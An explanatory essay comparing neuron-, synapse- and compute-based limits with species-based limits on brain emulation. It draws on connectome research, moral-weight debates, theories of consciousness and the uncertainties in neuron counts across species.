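# Neuron counts, synapse counts and compute as limits on brain emulation

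## Two ways to limit brain emulation: by size and by species

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce the workings of a particular brain, or of a species' typical brain, in enough detail that the model behaves as the animal does. Plans to emulate a millimetre-long worm go back to the 1990s. Plans for fruit flies and young zebrafish came later, and mice and humans are the long-term targets. Some philosophers want to restrict such models because a good enough copy might also reproduce the animal's capacity to suffer.

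A size rule restricts a brain emulation once it exceeds a set number of neurons, synapses or computer operations, while a species rule depends on which animal the emulation models. Nobody can directly measure sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so both rules use something easier to measure as a proxy for it.

### What an emulation copies

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through a nervous system. A neuron typically adds up the input it receives and, when the sum passes a threshold, fires a brief electrical pulse (a spike) down its output fibre, the axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions where one neuron makes another more or less likely to fire.

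A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them. Making one destroys the brain, because researchers fix the tissue chemically and cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, which they image under an electron microscope. Software then traces each cell from section to section, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, estimates that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

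Emulating a brain requires more than its connectome, the map of connections between its neurons. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, points out that a connectome leaves out how strongly each neuron influences the next and how experience changes that influence. It also leaves out what happens inside each cell. When the roundworm *C. elegans* steers towards a smell, one part of a single neuron's axon tracks the sweep of the head, another tracks the strength of the odour, and the neuron combines the two internally. A model with the right number of neurons and the right connections could still omit this internal processing.

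Brain simulation is a looser term than brain emulation and covers any computer model of neural activity, including models whose wiring follows statistical rules instead of copying an actual brain. For Zanichelli and colleagues, an emulation produces the right outputs because it runs the same internal dynamics as the original, at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation may produce them in some other way. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

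The web edition of the survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists what even a minimal emulation needs: approximately all the neurons, an accurate synapse-level connectome, a variety of cell types, neuron models at least as detailed as "point neurons" (which treat each cell as a single point that sums its input), and time steps short enough to follow spikes. The full report's threshold for a whole brain is 90% of the neurons, while the web edition's is 95% of the neurons and 95% of the brain's volume.

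### Why limit emulations, and Sandberg's analogy

A faithful emulation of a mouse with a virtual body would react to a pinch on its virtual tail as a mouse does. It is much harder to tell whether the emulation would feel pain. The question is more pressing because a laboratory can copy and rerun software as often as it likes. Birch fears an "explosion of suffering" if people experiment on emulated animals without limit.

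Some philosophers doubt that such a program could feel anything. Eric Mandelbaum, as summarised by Chomanski (2022) in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that consciousness may depend on the specific hardware of neurons, perhaps on the way they convert information between electrical and chemical form. If so, a model that copied only cells and connections would have no experiences. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold instead that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious.

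The case for precaution needs only a fair chance that Bostrom and Shulman are right, and Birch builds his framework on that condition. He calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to let people identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. On his account, an emulated insect, fish or mouse qualifies if it shows the same behaviour that made the living animal a candidate.

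Anders Sandberg, a philosopher with a background in computational neuroscience, had already proposed a similarly cautious rule for virtual animals, the principle of analogy, in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes its core, which is to assume that any emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it correspondingly. Sandberg told Live Science, for its article *Uploading the Mind*, that people will probably not agree on whether software can suffer and that there is no easy way to prove it, so it is safer to assume that the copy feels what the animal feels. In practice, that might mean giving an emulated mouse virtual painkillers or building it without a pain system.

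The principle leads naturally to a species rule. To apply the rule, a laboratory must first identify the animal its model copies. People's existing beliefs about that animal's capacity to suffer then carry over to the software. A legislator who wants a clear limit only has to specify which animals may not be emulated.

Sandberg, however, asks for care in proportion to the original, and a species rule of the kind considered here replaces that with a ban. The principle also assumes that there is an original, so the analogy does not apply to a network with random wiring, which is not a copy of anything.

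Sandberg also had the intuition behind a size rule. In the same Live Science interview, he recalled switching off his office computer one evening, realising that he was deleting a neural network, and wondering whether he was killing something. He decided that the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he was squashing as he walked across the floor. He thought a sufficiently complex network might be worth caring about, but did not say how complex it would have to be.

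### Five brains, from worm to human

Zanichelli and colleagues organise their survey around five organisms. The table gives the counts from the web edition, except for the mouse's synapse total, which is the product of the survey's figures for synapse density (about 500 million per cubic millimetre) and brain volume (420 to 460 cubic millimetres).

| Organism | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*), adult | about 300 | about 6,200 |
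| Zebrafish, larva of 5–7 days | about 100,000 | no figure yet |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | about 50 million |
| Mouse, adult | about 70 million | roughly 210–230 billion |
| Human, adult | about 86 billion | no figure given |

Synapse counts rise faster than neuron counts from worm to fly to mouse. A worm has about 20 synapses per neuron, a fly about 360 and a mouse around 3,000, so a mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly but more than 4,000 times as many synapses. A neuron limit and a synapse limit are therefore different rules, even if they agree on one animal.

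Synapse counts are also less certain than neuron counts. Birch cites about 100 million synapses for the fruit fly, twice the survey's figure. But neuron counts change as an animal grows. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, an adult zebrafish has about 10 million neurons, a hundred times as many as a larva.

When the survey came out in September 2025, researchers had made real progress towards emulation only for the three small animals. Work on mice and humans consisted of detailed models of pieces of cortex and very large simulations that tested what the hardware could do.

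### Two example rules

One definite rule of each kind makes the two approaches easier to compare. The example size rule forbids any run with more than 10 million simulated neurons, and the example species rule forbids emulating any mammal. Both rules are invented test cases and don't come from any law or published proposal.

The two rules give the same result for all five organisms in the table. Both allow emulation of the worm, the larval fish and the fly, and both prohibit emulation of the mouse and the human. The limit of 10 million neurons is about 70 times the fly's count and about one-seventh of the mouse's, so a limit several times higher or lower would give the same results.

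The two rules disagree in other cases. An adult zebrafish is right at the size limit but is not a mammal. A model of one small region of a mouse's brain is far below the size limit, but whether it counts as emulating a mouse depends on how the species rule defines its terms. A network of 50 million randomly connected neurons exceeds the size limit but doesn't correspond to any species.

The published proposals do not set a numerical limit. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial experience or knowingly risks it. Birch discusses that call and sketches a moratorium with a more definite scope, based on the kind of animal, which would include any neuron-by-neuron emulation of the nervous system of a sentience candidate. Chomanski reviews monitoring, research ethics boards, licences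 for people who build emulations, and an extension of the US Animal Welfare Act to emulated animals, none of which involves a neuron count, a synapse count or a quantity of computation. These are only a few academic works, and a funder's conditions or a country's regulations could still include a numerical limit.

### The case for each rule

A size rule is attractive because an inspector can apply it before anything runs. Every simulated neuron takes up memory, between 15 and 30 kilobytes for a mouse neuron by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate, so whoever books the computer has to know roughly how many neurons there will be. At that rate, the example limit of 10 million neurons would need 150 to 300 gigabytes, which is about the capacity of the largest single graphics processor the survey mentions (288 gigabytes). The inspector also doesn't have to decide what the model represents, because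 a copied mouse brain, a mixture of mouse and human parts and a randomly wired network all have a neuron count.

A limit on size also has some theoretical support. Bostrom and Shulman hold that significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation and complexity. If so, models below some size should raise no concern, though they do not say what that size is. Their claim is about what consciousness requires, so it gives no reason to think that every large model is conscious.

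A species rule can draw on knowledge about the animal that a count does not contain. Biologists and vets have watched mice for generations and know a good deal about what mice avoid and how they behave when something hurts. There is also unusually wide agreement that mammals are sentient. Birch reports having met very few people who can sustain a doubt that all mammals are. Some institutions already apply rules by type of animal. *The Interests of Digital Minds* describes how British law requires a licence and a cost-benefit assessment for every experiment on living vertebrates or cephalopods.

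One of Birch's formal proposals is that precautions for animals should follow markers of sentience rather than intelligence or brain size. This favours a species rule over a size rule, but it does not support drawing the line at mammals, because Birch counts all adult vertebrates and adult insects as sentience candidates.

### Four tests

A rule can fail to track sentience in two ways. It gives a false positive when it prohibits a case where sentience is very unlikely, and a false negative when it allows a case where sentience is a realistic possibility. On Birch's criteria, both example rules would give a false negative for a finished emulation of an adult fruit fly that behaves like a fly. Someone who thinks insects feel nothing would say the rules were right to allow it, so this test depends on evidence about animals and cannot be settled by examining the software.

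The second test is whether anyone can measure the property before the run, because afterwards the suffering that the rule is meant to prevent may already have happened. Neuron counts do well on this test. The number of operations is harder to establish. For a mouse brain, the full report gives about 0.1 petaFLOP/s, or a hundred trillion basic arithmetic steps per second, while the web edition gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s, at least fifty times as much. Species is easy to establish when the model comes from one animal's connectome, but much harder when the builders have pooled data from several.

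The third test is whether builders can alter a model to avoid the rule while keeping whatever made it a concern. An adult zebrafish has 10 million neurons. If a model with 90% of them still counts as a whole brain, a laboratory can leave out a million neurons and be well within the size limit with what the field would call a whole-brain model. The obvious way to avoid a species rule is to change a mouse model enough that its makers can deny it is a mouse.

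The last consideration is how many harmless projects the rule would stop. Birch concedes that the moratorium he sketches would cover very simple systems, which their designers generally assume are nowhere near complex enough for sentience. Stopping harmless projects could also harm animals, because emulations might one day replace them in experiments. A laboratory that is barred from emulating a mouse may experiment on real mice instead. Researchers would also lose the chance to manipulate a nervous system more finely than they can in a living animal.

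## Theory: whether more neurons mean more experience

A limit on simulated neurons makes sense only if the number of neurons is related to experience. People who think it is may hold one or more of three claims. The threshold claim is that a system needs some minimum number of neurons to feel anything. The intensity claim is that more neurons make pains and pleasures stronger. The moral-weight claim is that a being with more neurons matters more when its interests compete with another's.

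A size rule treats every model below the limit as safe, so it depends on the threshold claim. The intensity claim would support a sliding scale, with stricter precautions for bigger models. The moral-weight claim helps least, since someone could believe that a person's pain and a mouse's pain hurt equally, yet rank the person's higher because people have plans and families. Most of the literature is nevertheless about moral weight. It grew out of the practical problem of how charities and economists should compare a benefit to people with a benefit to chickens.

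### Neuron counts as a proxy for moral weight

*Vertebrate neuron counts* (2023), a supplement to William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, describes neuron count as a plausible but imperfect proxy for moral status, because it probably correlates with cognitive capacity. The simplest way to use this proxy is to multiply welfare by neuron count. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's about 220 million, so one unit of human welfare would count the same as about 390 units of chicken welfare.

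Suppose a charity can raise the welfare of either ten people or five thousand chickens by two points each. If welfare is weighted by neuron count, with each chicken counting for 1/390 of a person, the people gain 20 points and the chickens gain 10,000/390, or about 26, so the money should go to the chickens. Adam Shriver uses this example in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, but he leaves out a factor of two, gets 12.8 for the chickens and concludes that the money should go to the people. The error doesn't affect his argument that there is little support for the weighting itself.

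Shriver wrote his analysis in 2022 for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares the welfare of different species to help donors decide where to spend. He found surprisingly few explicit arguments for neuron counts, so he reconstructed the three he thought strongest.

One argument for giving more moral weight to animals with more neurons is that they are more intelligent, and that more intelligent animals matter more. Shriver doubts both steps. How much a brain can compute in a second also depends on how many synapses it has, how far apart its neurons are, how fast signals travel and how soon a neuron can fire again. Nobody can yet measure all of that for a whole brain. As for the second step, hardly anyone thinks a child's pain matters less because the child would do worse on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even reduce suffering, because someone who knows that a pain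 will soon be over can take comfort in that, and a simpler animal perhaps cannot.

A more direct argument is that extra neurons add to the amount of consciousness, or at least to the amount of pleasure and pain. Human brain scans are one way to test this, since people can report how much something hurts, but Shriver finds no consistent pattern in them. In one study, people with a thicker primary somatosensory cortex (a region that processes touch) were more sensitive to heat and cold pain. In people with chronic pain, however, researchers most often find that the regions associated with pain have shrunk. In 2013 Wager and colleagues trained a program that could tell from a scan whether someone was in acute physical pain with more than 90% accuracy. The program relied on decreases in activity in some places as well as increases in others, so counting active neurons would not have been enough.

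These studies compare people, whose neuron counts differ very little. They are good evidence against the claim that more active neurons mean more pain within a species, but much weaker evidence against it across species, such as between a fly and a mouse.

Shriver imagines replacing one direct connection in a small network with a chain of five neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The network now has 62.5% more neurons but still turns the same inputs into the same outputs. Shriver finds it implausible that the larger network could carry more moral weight. Defenders of neuron counts can reply that extra neurons usually do add capacity in animals, because evolution and development remove most useless ones. This reply doesn't support using neuron counts for software, because only programmers would remove useless neurons from a simulation, and they can also add as many as the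 computer will hold.

Extra neurons might still affect feeling by making it more finely graded. Shriver discusses two accounts of what this would do, both taken from an unpublished draft by the philosopher Henry Shevlin. On the "compression account", an animal with finer gradations distinguishes more levels of pain between the same two extremes. On the "expansion account", the extra levels push the extremes further apart, so the worst pain gets worse. Only the expansion account would support the intensity claim, and Shriver sees no particular reason to prefer it.

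He concedes the most in his third argument, the threshold claim. Pain seems to require some representation of the body in space, some way to register intensity and some connection to behaviour. Each of these takes neurons, so there must be a minimum number. But he gives no figure for it, and he points out that bees learn flexibly and even play with small brains. If particular abilities are what matter, he argues, it is better to test for them than to infer them from a neuron count.

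There is a minimum, then, but nobody knows where it is. Neither Shriver nor Bostrom and Shulman give a reason to set it at 10 million neurons rather than 10,000.

Shriver still thinks economists who now give animals no weight would do better to use neuron counts. He recommends including the counts as one weighted component in a measure that also covers abilities such as kinds of learning and memory.

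### Replies to Shriver

One reader of the summary that Rethink Priorities posted on a discussion forum suggested that the other things that determine processing power, such as the number of connections, probably rise with neuron count. If so, neuron count could track processing power well even though it causes little of it. This is plausible for animals but less so for simulations, where a programmer can vary the connections per neuron at will.

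Another reader, who wanted figures for government cost-benefit analysis, pointed out that estimated neuron counts exist for almost any species, while scientists have tried the mirror test (whether an animal recognises its own reflection) on only some. The researchers answered that if somebody must use a single number, the encephalization quotient may be better. It compares an animal's brain size with the typical brain size of animals with similar-sized bodies. A regulator could not use this quotient for a brain emulation, which has no body or has a virtual one whose size its builders choose.

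A third reader looked at the later estimates of welfare ranges that Bob Fischer published for the same project. An animal's welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst it can feel. The estimates fit a simple formula quite well, in which the welfare range is proportional to the neuron count raised to the power 0.188. With such a small exponent, large differences in neuron count become much smaller differences in welfare range. A human has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, but only about three times the welfare range. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, but its welfare range is also only about three times as large, which is hardly a reason to forbid emulating mice and ignore the emulation of fruit flies.

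With an exponent below one, many small minds also have a larger total welfare range than one large mind with the same number of neurons. A hundred larval zebrafish together have about as many neurons as one model at the example limit of 10 million. With an exponent of 0.188, their welfare ranges would add up to about 42 times the model's. *Small animals have enormous brains for their size*, another forum discussion, estimates that if moral weight were proportional to the square root of neuron count, the mites living on a person's body would together have at least 80 times that person's moral weight.

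The Rethink Priorities survey team warned against drawing strong conclusions from the fit. The estimates cover only a few very different animals. Brain size, neuron count and many other traits rise together across them, so almost any of those traits would fit about as well. The team had seen the same problem in surveys of the public.

### Surveys of how much people value animals

Scott Alexander started this line of work with *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He asked Tumblr users how many of each of six animals would equal one adult human in moral value. Fifty people who thought animals had moral value answered, 21 of them vegetarians. He compared their median answers with the number of each animal needed to match the neurons in one human cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. The neuron figure was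 53 for cows and 38 for pigs, and the median answers were 50 and 35.

A reader of the blog repeated the survey with 263 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, and got very different medians: 3 cows, 5 pigs or 25 chickens to equal one human. He paid three cents per survey, which may have led to careless answers. Rethink Priorities then collected 526 responses on the same site, from US residents only, at 40 cents each. Respondents could write that no number of the animal would equal a human, and the medians depend heavily on whether those answers are included.

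| Animal | Animals needed to match human cortical neurons | Alexander's median | Rethink Priorities' median, "no number" included | The same, "no number" excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster | 160,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 75 |
| Chicken | 320 | 500 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Cow | 53 | 50 | 50 | 6 |
| Pig | 38 | 35 | 50 | 10 |
| Elephant | 2.9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Chimpanzee | 2.6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Few respondents gave answers near the median. About three in ten thought four cows or fewer were worth one human, while another three in ten said it would take at least a million cows or that no number would be enough. Between 14% and 33% of respondents, depending on the species, rated the animal as equal to a human.

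The medians correlated strongly with cortical neuron counts in all three surveys, even though they differed so much. To see why, the team replaced the answers with a ranking of the six animals from 1 to 6. The correlation stayed as strong, and in two of the surveys it got stronger. Any measure that puts lobsters at the bottom and chimpanzees and elephants near the top will show a strong correlation on a test like this. Alexander has since marked his post as partially retracted.

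Even a close match would be weak evidence about sentience. The surveys measured how much people value animals, and people can value an animal for its intelligence, its looks or its resemblance to themselves. Shriver notes that a ranking by cuteness would also put chimpanzees above pigs, pigs above chickens and chickens above shrimps. One of Alexander's respondents admitted to knowing these animals mainly from zoo visits, videos and popular science articles, and to rating chickens lower, having never heard anything impressive about them. Lobsters have no cortex, so their figure in the table must be an extrapolation from their other neurons. The surveys also did not cover software, which has no face or fur to influence people's ratings.

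### What theories of consciousness imply about size

Scientific theories of consciousness try to identify what in a brain produces experience, so they might be a better guide than public opinion. But most specify a kind of activity or wiring without saying how much of it is needed. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) object to this in *Consciousness & the small network argument*. For each theory they consider, they describe a tiny network that meets the theory's criterion but that hardly anyone would call conscious.

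If feedback between neurons is enough for consciousness, two neurons that excite each other are conscious. If consciousness requires neurons to fire in synchrony, three are enough. A thermostat, with one "neuron" for the temperature sensor and one for the heater switch, satisfies theories based on a loop between perception and action. About seven neurons are enough to satisfy theories in which groups of neurons compete until one pattern wins and stabilises. Herzog and colleagues sketch a network of nine neurons that scores highly on an early mathematical measure of complexity, which Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998. The network has three tightly linked groups of three neurons, with only weak links between the groups.

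Herzog and colleagues argue that also requiring the network to be large would not solve the problem. They describe a line of ten billion neurons, each of which exchanges signals only with its two neighbours, and see no reason to think it is any closer to consciousness than a line of three. The example size rule would prohibit the longer line, which has a thousand times the permitted number of neurons.

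This is a strong argument that size is not sufficient for consciousness, but it does not rule out a threshold. Consciousness might require both the right organisation and a great many neurons, and those who make the argument also think complexity is of primary importance. The argument also depends on the intuition that two neurons feel nothing, which no one can test. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme has been willing to attribute faint consciousness to small networks. Anyone who agrees with him cannot assume that any network is too small to be conscious. It is also unclear, on this view, whether joining two conscious networks of three neurons would produce one mind, two or several.

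Global workspace theory, first proposed by Bernard Baars, has a more elaborate requirement. The brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for a shared "workspace", which broadcasts it to all the other processes. The theory requires several specialised processes and a way to broadcast, but no particular number of neurons for either. *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2005) uses what it calls a minimal network to model how people can miss a conspicuous sight while busy with something else. If the architecture alone were sufficient for consciousness, a compact model of this type would raise the small-network problem again. A network of 50 million randomly connected neurons would have no workspace. On this theory, the example size rule could therefore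 give a false negative for the small model and a false positive for the large network.

Integrated information theory, Tononi's later proposal, comes closest to providing a scale on which experience could grow with size. It identifies consciousness with integrated information, written Φ (phi), which measures how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. More neurons can mean more Φ, but only if the wiring integrates them. Tononi often illustrates this with the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. It holds about four-fifths of all human neurons, yet people born without one are conscious. According to the theory, the cerebellum has low Φ because it consists of many small modules that barely interact. By this reasoning, adding a cerebellum to a model of a human cortex would multiply the neuron count about fivefold but add almost nothing to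 the experience.

The theory is an even bigger problem for both example rules because Φ is a property of the physical hardware. In an ordinary computer, each transistor interacts with only a few others at a time. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch conclude that such a computer would have almost no consciousness whatever program it ran, even a perfect emulation of a human brain. The same emulation might be conscious if it ran on chips physically wired like the brain. A regulator who accepted this would inspect the chips and ignore both the number of simulated neurons and the species. Many people find other consequences of the theory absurd. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a big enough array of simple logic gates, suitably wired and doing nothing useful, would have more Φ than a human brain, and Tononi accepted this.

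Other philosophers rule out conscious software on different grounds. John Searle held that consciousness depends on the causal powers of biological tissue, and he compared a simulated mind to a simulated rainstorm, which gets nobody wet. Mandelbaum also doubts that software can be conscious. If they are right, no simulation of any size feels anything, and every project stopped by either example rule is a false positive. Their views are therefore relevant to whether emulation should be restricted at all, but not to whether a limit should be set by size or by species.

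Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role between senses, other mental states and behaviour. On this view, an emulation would feel what the animal feels if it preserved the organisation that gives the animal's mental states their causal roles, and we cannot tell whether it does by counting neurons.

### Copies and spare neurons

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asked whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He called the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. Copying software raises this question, which seldom comes up with animals.

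Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by pointing to the ethical consequences of Unification. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, and torturing someone would be harmless as long as an identical brain was already suffering elsewhere. In an infinite universe, every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere, so under Unification nobody could cause any pain. Bruno (2008), replying on a mailing list, called this last step "wishful thinking" because it infers how the world is from how it ought to be. The objection has some merit, but Bostrom also has an argument that does not rely on ethics. If each possible experience happened only once, mistaken observations would be as common as correct ones in a large enough universe, and measurements would no longer be evidence of anything.

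To find out when one mind becomes two, Bostrom imagines splitting a computer lengthwise while it runs a conscious program. He first draws an imaginary line down the middle of each wire, which changes nothing. He then replaces the line with a thin insulating sheet, and finally moves the two halves apart. He argues that one mind becomes two when the insulation is added. Before that, if one half of a wire had been blocked, its current could have flowed through the other half. Afterwards each half would respond only to its own inputs, so there are two computers.

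Suppose an engineer doubles every component but joins the two outputs before they reach the next component. The machine has twice as many parts, but its two halves can never diverge. Bostrom concludes that this adds no experience, because a single logic gate or memory cell is far too simple to have an experience. A second experience begins only when the independent stretch of circuitry is large enough to produce an experience by itself.

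The same reasoning should apply to simulated neurons, unless a single neuron can be conscious. *Single-Neuron Theory of Consciousness* proposes that it can, and that a person's apparently single mind is a "chorus of minds", one per neuron. The table applies this reasoning about simulated neurons to a hypothetical emulation of 6 million neurons that is assumed to be conscious.

| Arrangement | Simulated neurons | Experiences under Duplication | Experiences under Unification |
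|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 6 million | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical runs on separate computers | 6 million in each | 2 | 1 |
| One run, every neuron doubled and each pair's outputs joined | 12 million | 1 | 1 |
| One run, with 6 million extra neurons that only relay signals | 12 million | 1 | 1 |

If Bostrom is right, the example size rule forbids the two padded models even though their extra neurons add no experience, and allows the separate runs even though they double any suffering. A limit on the total across all runs would cover the separate runs, but it would still count the padded models' extra neurons.

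A commenter on Shriver's work described an intermediate case in which one robot's program runs on a single server and another's runs on a thousand servers that vote on what the robot should do. The commenter thought it obvious that the second robot's experience counts a thousand times over, although the robot would report nothing unusual. On Bostrom's account, the number of experiences depends on how often the servers vote. There are a thousand if each server computes independently for long stretches, and one if they vote after every elementary step.

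Bostrom also argues that the number of experiences need not be a whole number. A computer with unreliable parts might, by luck, go through exactly the right sequence of steps. He sees no sharp point at which growing unreliability would end the experience, so he suggests that such a machine could have, say, 0.85 of an experience. If the experience were pain, it would feel just as intense, but there would be less of it, as there is less pain when one person suffers instead of two. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists a similar open question: whether two equally intense pains could differ in how conscious they are.

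### Many minds in one brain

Brain scans can count against the intensity claim only if people can report every experience in their brains. One of Shriver's commenters objected that a brain may also contain experiences its owner doesn't know about. *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, by Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, examines this possibility. Their version of the argument has as its premises that some groups of neurons in a brain would be conscious if they operated alone, and that such a group stays conscious as part of a larger conscious system.

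A thought experiment by Ned Block gives the second premise some support. In it, the people of China use two-way radios to reproduce the workings of one human mind for an hour. Even if the whole system were conscious, the people taking part would still be conscious. Michael St. Jules supports the first premise with global workspace theory. If a broadcast to the entire brain makes information conscious, it is hard to see why a broadcast within one part of the brain would not do the same on a smaller scale.

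If every group of about 10,000 neurons had its own experiences, a human brain would hold 8.6 million extra subjects. Even a small chance of this greatly raises the expected number of subjects. Fischer and colleagues assign a probability of 0.2 to each of the two premises and to the idea that 10,000 neurons are enough. The combined probability is 0.008, which gives an expected 68,801 subjects in a human brain, including the one that speaks. The expected number for a chicken is 177. The ratio between the two is almost exactly the ratio of their neuron counts, so neurons could matter in proportion to their number in this way.

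The authors think the true probabilities are very low because few groups of neurons inside a brain play the causal role that functionalism requires. They also suspect that theories like the workspace theory may only predict when somebody will report an experience, and that people misuse them as explanations of experience itself. They recommend not acting on the hypothesis for now. Rethink Priorities' *Octopuses (Probably) Don't Have Nine Minds* is similarly cautious about better-known candidates for having multiple minds. Its author puts the probability at no more than 0.1 that a person with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres contains more than one subject, and at most 0.025 that an octopus has one mind in its head and eight in its arms.

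Some philosophers are more receptive to the idea that one brain can host several minds. Crummett (2022), in *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?*, calls it a live possibility that ordinary adults contain subjects who are not responsible for what the person does. Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, argues that typical human brains host many minds if minds depend only on the intrinsic physical properties of things like brains.

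The hypothesis gives a regulator more reason to worry about both large and small models. A model at the example limit of 10 million neurons contains a thousand groups of 10,000. If each probability in the estimate is 0.2, the expected number of extra subjects is eight. Those figures also imply a one-in-five chance that 10,000 neurons are enough for experience, but a network of that size is a thousand times smaller than the limit, so the rule would not cover it.

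## What cell counts and behaviour show across species

Since no theory gives a minimum number of neurons for sentience, a regulator might look for the animals with the fewest neurons that still show signs of sentience, and set the limit just below their count. This would require reliable neuron counts for many species and some behaviour that reliably indicates feeling.

### Two ways to count neurons

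Most published counts come from a method called the isotropic fractionator. A researcher grinds up a piece of brain in detergent, which breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei intact, and shakes the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly. Each cell has one nucleus, so the researcher can estimate the number of cells by counting the nuclei in a small measured drop and scaling up to the full volume. The researcher then uses an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons, to find what fraction of the cells are neurons.

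Counts differ a little between drops from the same sample. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, which counted neurons in birds and reptiles, used at least four drops per sample and added more until the counts varied by no more than 10%. The antibody also misses a few types of neuron, though *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats them as too rare to affect the totals.

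A more serious problem is that researchers have counted very few brains. The usual human figure of 86 billion neurons comes from four men aged 50 to 71. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) used the published summary to work out the four counts as roughly 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion. From their standard deviation of 8.1 billion, he calculated a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average in men.

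The only other whole-brain study Goriely found used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84. Their average was 67 billion neurons, with a range of 61 to 73 billion for the true mean, which barely touches the range for the men. The men's brains were heavier, but weight may not explain the difference, because the heavier brains among the women did not have more neurons. The lightest, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion, and the second heaviest had the fewest, 62 billion. Goriely also considers age and undetected errors in laboratory procedure, but cannot settle on an explanation. Counts for the human cortex alone are no more consistent. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies, with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

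The other method is to count the neurons in a connectome. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped the brain of one female fruit fly and found 139,255 neurons, after about 33 person-years of proofreading. When proofreaders went over 826 of the neurons again, the new versions were a 99.2% match to the old ones by volume. But Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, dissolved brains of the same species and counted 199,380 neurons.

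The two counts differ by more than their totals suggest. About 19,000 neurons in the connectome have their cell bodies outside the brain, mostly in the eyes, so a count of nuclei in the brain should not include them. Without them, the connectome has about 120,000 neurons, compared with Raji and Potter's 199,000. Most of the gap is in the central brain, the part between the two optic lobes, where the connectome has about 34,000 neuron cell bodies and Raji and Potter counted 101,000.

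The connectome's neuron count is probably more accurate than Raji and Potter's. A later map of a male fly, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, contains 166,691 neurons in the brain and nerve cord together, still fewer than Raji and Potter found in the brain alone. Their counts from single brains varied by about 25%, and pooling three brains at a time reduced the variation to 8%. Pooling reduces random variation, but it would not correct a method that consistently counts too many nuclei.

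Synapse counts depend on definitions as well as methods. Software detected about 130 million synapses in the female fly's brain, but Dorkenwald and colleagues could trace both sides to identified neurons for only 54.5 million. This probably explains why some authors say the fly has 50 million synapses and others say 100 million. In flies, a single sending site usually faces several receiving sites. The male map has 46 million sending sites and 312 million receiving sites, so a rule that capped emulations at 100 million synapses would allow an emulation of this fly only if it counted sending sites.

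Errors in neuron counts would not affect an inspector, who only has to count simulated neurons, but they matter to whoever chooses the limit. An error of 13 billion in the count for the human brain makes no difference to a limit of 10 million neurons, but a smaller error could change which side of the limit an animal with a few million neurons falls on.

### Fish, the animals nearest the limit

Many of the animals closest to 10 million neurons are fish, and biologists have counted neurons in very few of them. The roughly 35,000 species of ray-finned fish make up about half of all vertebrate species, and according to Harvard University's *A Skull Full of Surprises* (2026), researchers know little about the diversity of their brains. Estimates for an adult salmon, extrapolated from other animals, range from 8 million neurons, which the example size rule would allow, to 1.9 billion.

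The neuron count is uncertain even for the zebrafish, one of the most studied animals in neuroscience. Zanichelli and colleagues put the adult at about 10 million neurons. But when Estienne, Simion and colleagues (2024), in *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, dissolved the brains of 11 fish species, they found only 8.9 million cells in the adult zebrafish brain, including glia and other non-neuronal cells. If their specimens were typical, an adult zebrafish has fewer than 9 million neurons, and the example size rule allows its emulation.

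A zebrafish may have far fewer than 10 million neurons. In *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons*, Teles, Melo and colleagues (2025) found two other cells for every neuron in another fish, the Mozambique tilapia. At that ratio, a zebrafish would have about 3 million neurons. This is a rough guess, because the ratio might well differ between species, but it is a reason not to rely on the round figure of 10 million.

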